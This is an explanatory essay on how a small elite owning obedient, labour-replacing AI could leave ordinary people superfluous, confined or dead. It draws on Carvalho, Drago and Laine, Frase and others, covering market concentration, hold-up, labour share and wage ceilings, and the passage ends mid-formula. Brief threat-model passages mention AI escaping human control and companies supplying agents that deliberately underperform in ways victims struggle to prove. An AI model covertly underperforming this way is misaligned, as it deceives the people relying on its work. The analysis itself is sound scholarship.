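# What could happen to ordinary people if a small elite controlled an AI-run economy

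## The scenarios and what they assume

Economists, political writers and AI researchers have described scenarios in which artificial intelligence does most of the work, a small group of people owns or commands it, and everyone else loses the bargaining power that came from being needed. In these scenarios the AI obeys, and the danger comes from the people who control it, who would have little reason to care what happens to everyone else. Three outcomes recur: ordinary people live on whatever the owners allow them, the owners confine them, or the owners kill them or let them die.

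*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on the politics of advanced AI, defines labour-replacing AI as AI that leaves human work at the vast majority of paid tasks with at most a trivial market value, because it does those tasks better, faster or more cheaply. The term covers robots as well as software. Owners, here, are the small group that owns or controls the AI systems, machines, land and energy on which production depends. They may be officials as well as shareholders. Ordinary people are those who live mainly by selling their labour or on public support and who hold little productive property. This includes a surgeon with a mortgage as well as a warehouse worker. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to influence the decisions that govern one's life, and it can happen to people who still have a comfortable income.

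### Three outcomes

Economic superfluity is the condition of people whose work, taxes and spending no longer matter to those who control production. A former payroll clerk could be in this position in a country where machines keep the books, drive the lorries and run the clinics. A fund financed by the owners covers her rent and food, and she may live better than she did when she worked. But if the fund's directors cut payments to districts where people have been protesting, she has no job to strike from, the treasury does not depend on her taxes, and no firm needs her custom.

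Confinement can be to labour or to a place. In the first kind, people are kept working by force, by law or because they have no other way to live. A couple in the same country might cook and serve meals in an owner's house. A machine could do both jobs, but the owner likes having human servants, and the couple would lose their home if they were dismissed. Their relatives might live behind a checkpoint, in a district that nobody may leave without a permit.

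The third outcome could happen with or without an order to kill. If the owners wanted a river valley for power stations and data centres, they could stop sending grain and electricity to the towns there and have machines guard the roads out, and the people would starve. Owners who feared a revolt might instead give the order, and no human soldier would be in a position to refuse it.

### Neither runaway AI nor a coup

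In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that an economic and political elite will emerge from the AI revolution with new forms of power. He calls this problem "Humans vs Humans" and separates it from much of the public worry about AI, which concerns systems that escape human control. To illustrate, he retells an episode of *Love, Death & Robots* in which a superintelligent yogurt gains supreme power over the United States. Carvalho interprets the yogurt as the new elite, though most viewers would take it for AI.

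Making AI reliably obedient would keep it from escaping human control, but it wouldn't help people whose problem is the elite it obeys. It may even make their position worse, since a robot army is more useful to rulers if it obeys. The scenarios also assume that somebody works out how to make very capable AI obey. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that companies are not on track to align an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. If they are right, the owners may lose control of their machines before they have much chance to abuse that control. The line between the danger from AI and the danger from its owners is also not perfectly clear. In Drago and Laine's worst case, humanity dies out because money and power slowly favour the growth of AI over human prosperity, even though the machines never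 rebel.

The scenarios here could unfold over decades without breaking any law, through share purchases, hiring freezes and budget cuts. The small group might still gain its position through a coup, a sudden seizure of the state. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI makes coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with a military action, but whoever controls an automated army can write the permissions into its code. A coup would not be enough on its own, because a dictator who seized an economy that ran on human labour would still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

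### The four conditions

The scenarios rest on four conditions, and each outcome in its full form requires all of them.

1. Machines can do nearly all work.
2. A small group controls the machines.
3. That group needs ordinary people neither as workers nor as customers.
4. Ordinary people cannot force a better deal.

The words "nearly all" matter most in the first condition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose history of technology Carvalho takes as his starting point, expected AI to lower many people's wages without creating a workless future. That would be bad, but workers whom firms still need can still strike. Carvalho looks past that forecast because industrial machines took over manual tasks and people moved to work that needed intelligence, whereas AI takes over the intelligent work and may leave people no more advanced work to move to. He adds that people who compete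 with AI may invest less in learning, and the loss of skill would let AI replace them sooner. There is a little evidence for this, though not enough to show a general collapse of human skill. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which junior engineers who relied on coding agents worked not much faster than others and understood their own work less when quizzed.

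The second condition fails if capable AI becomes cheap to build and run, because ordinary people could then own some of what replaces them. Carvalho's account of economic concentration depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up with the leading models.

The third condition has two parts, and one could hold without the other. Owners and workers have so far needed each other, so each could make demands. Automation ends the owners' need for workers, but it does not obviously end their need for buyers, and a firm that sells to the public has some interest in the public having money.

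Votes, courts, strikes and revolt all affect whether the fourth condition holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios, in a remark Sun quotes, that democracy's balance of power is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". If Amodei is right, the fourth condition follows in part from the first and third. The fourth does not hold yet. The pollster David Shor told an audience of AI employees and campaigners in February 2026 that 79 per cent of American voters worry that the government has no plan to protect workers. An advertisement promising to make those who profit from AI pay their share was among the best performers in his firm's tests.

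Because the four conditions are linked, guessing a probability for each and multiplying them as if they were independent would make the combined probability too low. Machines that can replace clerks and drivers, for example, can probably replace police officers too, which makes revolt harder. The four conditions remove the owners' practical reasons to treat people well, but they don't give them a reason to treat people badly. What happens next depends on what the owners want, what they fear, and whether they compete with one another.

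### From a grid of four futures to the "permanent underclass"

Peter Frase set out the basic structure in *Four Futures* (2011), an essay written for the socialist magazine *Jacobin* during the Occupy Wall Street protests. Frase assumes an economy that needs no human labour at all. He describes four possible societies, which differ in whether energy and raw materials are abundant or scarce, and in whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls access to it.

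| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Communism: nobody has to work for a living, and goods are in effect free | Rentism: machines could supply everyone, but owners of patents and copyrights charge for every use |
| Scarcity | Socialism: nobody has to work, and everyone receives a right to use a certain quantity of energy and resources | Exterminism: the elite lives in plenty, no longer needs the poor, and eliminates them |

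Two of the four societies free everyone from forced work, so full automation by itself determines very little about what happens to ordinary people. Rentism, named after economic rent, the income from controlling a scarce asset, meets only half of the third condition, because people are superfluous as producers but the owners still need them to pay licence fees. Frase also imagines the rich in that society hiring many servants as a mark of status, which comes close to confinement to labour. Enclaves, the guarded areas that separate the rich from everyone else, appear under scarcity and hierarchy as a stage on the way to exterminism.

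Frase doesn't estimate how likely his four societies are. He calls them "abstracted ideal types" and points out that abundance and equality are matters of degree. He wrote before the present generation of AI, with 3-D printers and factory robots in mind.

Two texts applied the question to advanced AI in 2025. Carvalho's economics discussion paper, published in January, deliberately examines a worst case, a "tail risk" that is unlikely but catastrophic, in which AI impoverishes most people and possibly exterminates them. He suggests that the fate of indigenous societies under colonialism may be a better guide to this outcome than earlier rounds of automation. In April, Drago and Laine argued that powerful actors who earn their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people, which they call the intelligence curse.

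Drago and Laine consider a wider range of outcomes than Carvalho does. The best resembles a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where everyone lives well on the proceeds of machines, as Norwegians do on oil. Even then, nobody without capital can affect the wider world. In a worse outcome, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy with almost unchecked power, and the worst is extinction. Drago and Laine treat none of these outcomes as inevitable, and much of their work concerns technology and institutions that might keep people relevant.

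By the spring of 2026, Sun found, people in San Francisco's AI industry were using "permanent underclass" for the theory that individuals have a short time left to build wealth before machines replace human labour and freeze everyone in their current class. "Underclass" had come into wide use in the United States in the 1960s, as a word for factory workers left behind by postwar automation. Sun's industry sources voiced more extreme concern in private and were optimistic on the record. However, people who build a technology have their own reasons for believing it will change everything, and Sun notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the scenario.

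The phrase has since spread to China, where 格隆 (2026), in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is going round Silicon Valley"), objects to the second condition by asking why the elite should expect to survive. 格隆 points out that Europe's aristocrats also thought their position permanent until industrial war destroyed its basis. Today's elites, on this account, depend on private information, fees for distribution and the size of their organisations. AI erodes all of these, because a dozen engineers can now copy the core functions of a product that once took thousands of people. This is a good argument against the survival of particular companies, but a weaker one against the condition itself. The essay ends with power passing to a new owner, and a small group of newcomers would satisfy the condition as well as the old elite.

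### How far machines can do the work in December 2026

The first condition is the easiest to check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it. On METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

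A model's time horizon measures the amount of human labour it can replace at a 50 per cent success rate, according to a January note from METR (2026). People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models usually finish much faster than people. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent interval running from under two hours to over twenty. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in those human times, however, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

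Success half the time is a low standard for dismissing an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At the higher standard of 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

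Work that calls for judgment lags too. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. All of this is desk work, but the first condition also covers nursing, roofing and cooking. Drago and Laine (2025) thought capable robots were further away than AI that matches people at mental work. So the condition does not hold today, although AI is quickly getting closer to meeting it for desk work with checkable answers.

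Forecasters disagree about how quickly the remaining progress will come. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their updated forecast relies most heavily on an uncertain estimate by METR that Anthropic now makes AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself causing perhaps four fifths of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was below 4 per cent even in the group's most aggressive model.

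The economic consequences could take longer. Matthew Barnett, a researcher quoted by Drago and Laine, put the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125. He made that guess by early 2025, before the latest advances. It concerns wages, while Lifland and colleagues forecast AI's abilities. Both forecasts could be right if firms are slow to adopt AI.

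American employment figures show no mass unemployment, though November 2026 was a poor month. Employers cut 6,000 jobs while the unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Economists had expected 90,000 new jobs, and revisions took 78,000 off the totals for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The fall in the unemployment rate, from 4.1 per cent, is less encouraging than it looks because the labour force shrank by 178,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026).

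Weak hiring alongside low unemployment is roughly what Drago and Laine predict for the start of labour replacement, when firms stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone, but an ordinary slowdown looks much the same. They expect replacement to begin in white-collar firms, whereas hiring in November was flat in every major industry, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). That breadth counts somewhat against AI as the main cause. There is better evidence of an effect in a narrower group. Sun reports falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service.

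## How a small group could come to control the economy

Machines that did nearly all the work could make everyone richer if everyone owned some of them. The second condition is that a small group owns or controls them instead. Carvalho describes in detail how this could happen without a conspiracy, through a series of short-sighted adjustments, each a response to the one before.

### From legal exemptions to hold-up

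Carvalho expects the process to begin with government. American policymakers, afraid of losing to China and eager for economic growth, would remove rules that slow AI down: restrictions on land for data centres, limits on their power supply, and laws that protect privacy and intellectual property. The state would also fund the leading companies and guard them, because an AI model is a file of numbers that a spy could copy. It might also limit the number of competitors, since a government racing China would rather have one model that is as capable as possible than many cheaper ones. Carvalho calls the resulting partnership "the AI complex". The rest of the economy would remain under the old laws and shrink.

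In January 2025 Carvalho could point to President Trump's cancellation of the previous administration's order on AI safety, and to Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar joint venture in AI infrastructure that its backers announced at the White House. Both show political favour, but neither exempts AI companies from competition law, and such an exemption matters more for the later steps.

The favoured companies would then take over other parts of the supply chain, including land, power stations, chip makers and the firms that turn AI into business products. State backing lets them borrow cheaply and outbid others. Many firms would want to join, because regulation is lighter inside the complex and the state provides the security. Owning one part of the supply chain also gives a company power over the next. For example, a cloud company with its own AI models could favour its own services over its competitors',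 as the LPE Project's *antimonopoly and artificial intelligence* points out. So far the evidence is modest. Carvalho mentions a nuclear-powered data centre that Amazon bought for $650 million and Microsoft's agreement to buy fusion power that does not yet exist. Big industrial companies have always secured their inputs, and these deals fall far short of what he calls an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy.

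An AI company could also take a firm's profits without buying the firm. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party to a deal can demand more after the other has made an investment it cannot undo. Suppose an insurer spends 50 million dollars a year on claims staff. An AI supplier offers to do the work for 10 million, so the insurer dismisses the staff and rebuilds its systems around the AI. At renewal, the supplier asks for 45 million. The old staff have scattered, and recruiting and training new ones would cost more than the insurer would save by refusing, so it pays and most of the savings from automation go to the supplier.

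The hold-up fails if a rival offers a similar service for 12 million, because the supplier can then charge only that much plus the cost of switching. Carvalho accepts this, and his argument requires the leading AI companies to act together, which would be easier if the government had limited their number and relaxed antitrust law for them. Accounting, clerical work, customer support, sales and consulting would be exposed first. Capable robots would also expose industries that depend on physical labour.

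AI companies could also use this dependence for political ends. They could cut off a firm they disliked, or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. They could also supply an AI agent that works slightly worse than it should, and the victim would struggle to prove it. If citizens lost their jobs, their government would lose its income tax revenue and have to bargain with these companies over how to tax them.

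### Controlling more than one owns

Carvalho also gives an example of how one person could use their own wealth to control companies worth far more. An investor buys 51 per cent of a company worth 100 billion dollars. With a majority of the votes, the investor has that company buy 51 per cent of ten others, each worth 10 billion, and has each of those buy 51 per cent of ten more, each worth 1 billion.

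| Tier | Companies | Combined value | Investor's share of profits | Value of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | $100 billion | 51% | $51 billion |
| Middle | 10 | $100 billion | 26% | $26 billion |
| Bottom | 100 | $100 billion | 13.3% | $13.3 billion |
| Total | 111 | $300 billion | 30% | about $90 billion |

Carvalho describes this as control of 300 billion dollars' worth of companies with a 90-billion-dollar investment. The 90 billion is the value of the investor's claim on profits, added up across the tiers. The investor has spent only 51 billion, because the companies paid for the rest. If they paid with assets they already had, both totals also count some wealth twice, since each stake is included in the value of the company that owns it and in the value of the company it is a share of. Without the double counting, the companies would be worth 198 billion. In either case,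 one person controls 111 companies with 51 billion dollars and can always outvote the outside shareholders, who put up most of the capital.

Competition authorities could easily miss such a pyramid. Their usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, sums the squared market shares of firms in a single industry. An investor who bought one company in each of a hundred industries would not change the index in any of them. Carvalho therefore wants authorities to map chains of ownership across the whole economy. However, his example is only a calculation, and he does not show that anyone in AI is building such a pyramid.

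### Cheap models that anyone can download

Carvalho's paper includes a section on how AI models that anyone can download could stop his mechanism from working. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released one, the reasoning model R1, nine days before the paper's date. If capable AI is cheap to build and run, the insurer facing a bill for 45 million dollars can run another model on its own computers, and nobody can threaten to cut off its access.

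Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could, as with a railway line. AI seems to fit this description because training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap. In theory, a model should also gain from its users, whose data would improve it and attract more users. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found monopolies or near-monopolies in parts of the AI supply chain.

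Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer both points in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They argue that high fixed costs create a monopoly only if those costs are large compared with the market, and that a training run of about $1 billion is small compared with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. They also argue that user data now matters little, because models improve mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

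Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that companies with far less money can stay close behind the leaders. The cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a model that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 12.5 million in two years. Making a model much better also takes an enormous increase in computing power, so a rival with far less money can build one that is only slightly worse. OpenAI spent more than 100 million dollars training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. DeepSeek reported training its stronger V3 for just over 5 million. Critics object that the lower figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

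The price of using AI models has fallen. In January 2025, OpenAI charged 10 dollars per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models read) for its best public model. That August, it charged 1.25 dollars for a better one. Goldstein and Salib write that by early 2026, DeepSeek, Qwen and other developers of downloadable models were regularly matching what the leaders had offered six months before, often for free. The best downloadable models are now Chinese, and American companies have begun to build on them. Barnett (2026) also sees real competition among the large platforms and little basis yet for antitrust action.

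This is strong evidence against hold-up by the makers of AI models, at least for now. But a six-month gap may not always be harmless. If Anthropic is already advancing at twice the historical rate, as METR estimates, it makes a year of ordinary progress in six months, and a company that reached human-level AI first could do a great deal with that lead. Governments could also restrict downloadable models on security grounds, which Carvalho thinks would give the leading companies protection from competition that they didn't have in the open market.

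A free model still needs chips and electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors when Carvalho wrote, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the machines that print them. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, though they note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to enter Nvidia's market for AI chips.

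In another scenario, competition makes AI companies enormous but not especially rich. By 2045 the world economy has grown about sixfold, to 672 trillion dollars a year. Four AI companies have automated 6 per cent of it and take in 10 trillion dollars each, but competition has cut their profit margins to about 1 per cent, similar to a grocery chain's. Each makes 100 billion dollars a year in profit, roughly what Apple or Google makes today, and wealth may be more equal than it is now.

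In the sketch, only 6 per cent of the economy is automated, which is far short of the first condition. People still do most of the work, and cheap AI can make their labour more productive. If machines did nearly everything, the savings from cheap AI would go to whoever owned what was still scarce, such as land, energy, chips and established businesses. Carvalho makes a similar point using the internet boom. In the 1990s investors expected the suppliers of network equipment, such as Cisco, to make the great fortunes, but Google, Facebook and Amazon made them with businesses that ran on the network. Cheap AI might change who the owners are, but there could still be only a few of them.

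### Where the income goes

Economists use the labour share, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, to measure how income is divided between workers and owners. For American businesses outside farming, it was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). It peaked at 66.2 per cent in 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) and was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

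A broader measure gives a similar result. Workers' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of all the income produced in the United States in the third quarter of 2026. That puts the year on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Workers' share of income falls when their pay grows more slowly than their output. In the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent, while hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter alone.

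AI cannot have caused most of the fall in labour's share of US national income, because the fall began long before any company could buy a useful language model. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dated its start to 2001 in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). At its average rate of decline since 2000, the share would take more than a century to reach zero, so the scenarios depend on it falling much faster.

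Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed up the decline because investment in data centres is crowding out house building and manufacturing. Data centres employ very few people for the money invested in them, so demand for labour falls and wages grow more slowly or even shrink, though Krugman thinks mass unemployment is unlikely. This effect comes mainly from building AI rather than from machines replacing people, and it could fade if the building boom ended.

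The larger change would come if machines no longer needed people to work with them. Thomas Piketty claims that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on the economist Philip Trammell's newsletter, argues that he is probably wrong about the past but probably right about the future. By its account, extra hammers are worth less when there are too few people to use them, but they make each worker more valuable, so as the rich accumulated capital, their returns fell and everyone's wages rose. If robots can work without people, accumulating them need not raise anyone's wages.

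A falling labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. Krugman stresses that they don't, so he thinks a shift from wages to profits also strengthens what he calls oligarchy, the financial and political dominance of a very small and very wealthy class. Nineteen American households added 1.8 trillion dollars, about the size of Australia's economy, to their wealth in two years. That figure comes from the economist Gabriel Zucman, who gave it to Jennifer Harris for a *New York Times* article quoted in the blog post *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026). Figures for the largest fortunes are rough because some of the very rich hide wealth in tax havens, as Krugman warned in a Stone Center article (2025).

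Below those few households is a larger group that is rich from both work and property. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, put about 3 per cent of Americans in the top tenth for all three of pay, income from capital and total income. This group has grown steadily since the early 1980s. In Mexico the figure is under 1 per cent, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there seldom own enough to rank among the leading capitalists. Milanović and Gilman expect AI to test this combination of good jobs and large portfolios. If AI takes the jobs, a highly paid lawyer with modest savings would become an ordinary person in the sense used here, while one with a large portfolio might remain an owner.

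### What owning shares would change

The obvious remedy is for ordinary people to buy shares in AI companies. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) includes spreading ownership among its proposed policies. One objection has been that the best AI investments were closed to the public. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* summarises this argument and gives the example of Databricks, a software company that put off selling shares on the stock market and raised 4 billion dollars privately in its twelfth lettered funding round. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 weakened that objection, since anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of a leading AI company.

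Unlike welfare recipients, shareholders receive their income by right. A government would have to violate property rights to cut off dividends in one district in response to protests there. But buying shares does little to close the gap. If AI stocks rose tenfold, a former payroll clerk with 20,000 dollars invested would have 200,000, and an owner with 20 billion would have 200 billion. People with no savings would gain nothing. And if Goldstein and Salib are right about thin margins, AI companies may be the wrong thing to own, because the gains would go elsewhere in the economy.

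Control of companies is harder to spread than the income from them. In Carvalho's pyramid, outsiders could hold 49 per cent of every company and never win a vote. Millions of small shareholders would be in the same position unless someone voted their shares as a block. A public fund with a majority stake could do this, but its directors would then control the machines. Ordinary people would be safe only if they could dismiss those directors.

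### Whether the owners could keep control

Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that the owners would also lose everything, first to the state and then to the machines. In a fully automated economy, AI would do the work and the state would enforce property rights, so neither would need the small group of shareholders. The old aristocracy supplied officers for the army, but the new rich would have only legal titles, which are worth nothing unless the state honours them. In a war for its survival, the state would want their factories, and if they resisted, it would arrest them and take the factories.

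States that respect property have usually done better than states that seize it, because people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. Borretti argues that obedient machines remove this penalty. If generals took over the board of a missile factory run by AI, the factory would keep making missiles. The owners would lose the same protection that ordinary people had already lost, because nobody would need their cooperation either.

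Borretti assumes that whoever held legal title to the machines would control them. But if a company's founders kept the access codes, or could shut the models down, seizing the shares would not give the state control of the machines. Borretti expects the state to keep autonomous weapons out of private hands, as it does nuclear weapons, though the state might still buy the software that runs them from the companies it wanted to seize. In Carvalho's AI complex, the companies and the security services would by then have merged, so the officials who could order a seizure might be partners of the owners they were meant to dispossess.

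In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that capitalists would give way to managers who ran industry on behalf of the state. The managers did rise, but as Milanović and Gilman note, they became capitalists themselves. Officials with the power to expropriate AI companies might likewise prefer to own a share of them.

Even if the state seized all the machines, the second condition would still hold, because the officials who command them would be owners too. What happened to everyone else would depend heavily on who controlled those officials. Borretti mentions the dispossessed only to say that they would not rise up to save the billionaires. Yet if the state is strong enough to expropriate the owners, voters who still control it could take the machines for public benefit, as long as they acted before the officials stopped needing their votes.

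In the last stage of Borretti's argument, human leaders lose control too. Because they sleep and think slowly, states that leave more decisions to AI would beat those that leave fewer, until the remaining leaders merely choose from lists that machines have written. This depends on intense rivalry between states, and a government without a close rival could make decisions more slowly. Rulers could also set the aims of a war and let AI handle only the parts that require speed, although a machine that can predict their every choice would leave them little real authority. Ordinary people would not regain their leverage in any of these cases.

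Borretti allows for one possible exception, in which people keep some kinds of productive work alongside the machines and an economy that uses both outperforms one run by AI alone. A state in that position would have a practical reason to keep its people willing to work.

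## Why being needed as workers has protected people

In most countries today, the state has a financial reason to look after its people. Its revenue comes largely from taxes on their work and spending, so it collects more when they are healthy and well trained, and schools and clinics partly pay for themselves. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states, companies and large bureaucracies care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. The argument that AI endangers ordinary people starts from this claim and has three premises.

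1. Rulers and firms invest in people mainly because those people produce, pay tax, fight or could threaten them.
2. Labour-replacing AI removes these reasons.
3. Once the reasons have gone, the investment and the political voice that came with it will sooner or later go too.

If all of this is true, ordinary people could lose their schools, their incomes and their influence over government in an economy far richer than today's. The series grew out of a blog post, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental work a person can. Many readers thought the post was about the gap between rich and poor. Its author later added that the wider worry was that society would have less incentive to care about humans at all, while machines would make existing powers harder to dislodge.

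### What workers could withhold

Software companies in Silicon Valley used to give their engineers stock options, free meals at all hours and a laundry service because they needed them to stay. Doing their laundry did little for revenue, but an engineer who felt well treated was less likely to leave for a competitor. Drago and Laine add in a footnote that this was true at least until AI became good at programming.

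Governments depend on people in a similar way. Taxes on companies made up only 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that figure rises towards the share of revenue that some states get from oil, which would mean the intelligence curse is taking hold.

Carvalho traces mutual dependence back to the feudal estate. The lord specialised in violence and could not grow his own food, so he relied on a steward, a clerk, a butcher, a blacksmith and the peasants who worked his land, and custom obliged him to protect them. But as Carvalho says, the estate was also a system of forced labour. Serfs and slaves were as necessary to their masters as any engineer is to an employer, and being needed did not make them free. It protects people from neglect, but it gives them bargaining power only if they can also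 withhold their work or take it elsewhere. Drago and Laine therefore state their first premise too broadly.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) suggests how modern workers gained that power. For most of the past two centuries, machines such as the bulldozer made workers more valuable, and the median wage for an hour's work has risen more than tenfold since 1820. Most useful knowledge was also inside people's heads, where owners could not buy it outright as they could a factory. No one person could hold enough of it to run even a medium-sized business, so owners had to share decisions with the people who knew how things worked.

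Knowledge in software is different because one company can own it and copy it without limit. Brynjolfsson warns that even if the output of a fully automated economy were shared widely, recipients would have little power to stop anyone from changing the arrangement. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since engineers could concentrate on tools that help people do new things. He also cites his earlier work on 950 occupations, which found none that machine learning could perform completely, though it predates today's models.

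### How much incentives decide

Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions change very slowly, but they expect incentives to reshape them in the long run because states compete. They take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 work by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread, and economic inequality fell.

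On this account, rulers can't always choose the society they like best, because a kinder state that fights or produces less effectively may lose to a harsher one. Liberal democracies have prospered in the industrial age partly because educated, free people were also productive. If machines broke that link, a government that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, whether or not they worked, might fall behind a rival that spent the same money on more machines.

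The strength of this pressure would depend on what the support costs. If output grew twentyfold, a state could keep its whole population at today's standard of living for 5 per cent of its output, and would have to cut that support only in a very close race. This abundance is one reason some writers don't expect owners to leave everyone else behind. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* treats capture by oligarchs as a very narrow range of possible futures between total annihilation and abundance for all.

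Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the competition, but reply that neither rivalry between states nor human greed has a natural stopping point, and that international tension has risen at a time of record wealth. This is a good reason not to rely on generosity, but it doesn't show that generosity would fail. The historical examples are also limited. The change from bronze to iron shows that technology can alter who holds power, but it gives little idea of how long a modern constitution would last after its economic basis had gone.

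Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would protect people once their work was no longer needed, because people who no longer work together would lose much of their contact with one another. A feudal lord knew his blacksmith, but an owner whose household and business ran on machines might know nobody who lived on public support. People tend to feel less sympathy for those they never meet.

### The ceiling on wages

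Employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs for the same task. Suppose a seamstress can alter two garments an hour, and a robot that costs 40 dollars an hour to hire can alter twenty. Each alteration by the robot costs the shop 2 dollars, so the shop will pay the seamstress at most 2 dollars a garment, or 4 dollars an hour. If the price of robots halves, so does the most she can earn, even though she sews as well as before.

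Economists usually answer this with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country can gain from trade with another that makes everything more efficiently. A robot altering a jacket cannot do anything else at the same time. If robots are scarce and a chip factory will pay 600 dollars an hour for one, a tailor's shop has to match that price, so an alteration that takes a robot three minutes costs 30 dollars. A seamstress who takes ten times as long can still earn almost 60 dollars an hour by charging slightly less.

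This reply is correct, but the wage it promises falls as manufacturers build more robots and the best uses for them fill up.

| Price of a robot per hour | Cost of one alteration by robot | Most the seamstress can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $30 | $60 |
| $100 | $5 | $10 |
| $40 | $2 | $4 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $1 |

Comparative advantage means that a worker will have something useful to do, but it does not guarantee that the pay will cover her food. Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, gives the example of the horse. The number of horses in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960, as cars and tractors spread. Horses could pull as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

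Restrepo (2025) works out the general case in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and accessory work, which does not. Bottleneck work includes growing food, producing energy and doing science, while accessory work might include crafts, fine dining and academic economics.

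If machines did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the machines' output would keep growing while the people's output stayed the same and held back the whole economy. Machines therefore have to take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. Ricardo's principle allows this, because when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their prices. In Restrepo's model, the machines are the large country.

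In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, output eventually follows this formula:

*Y = A × (Q + C)*

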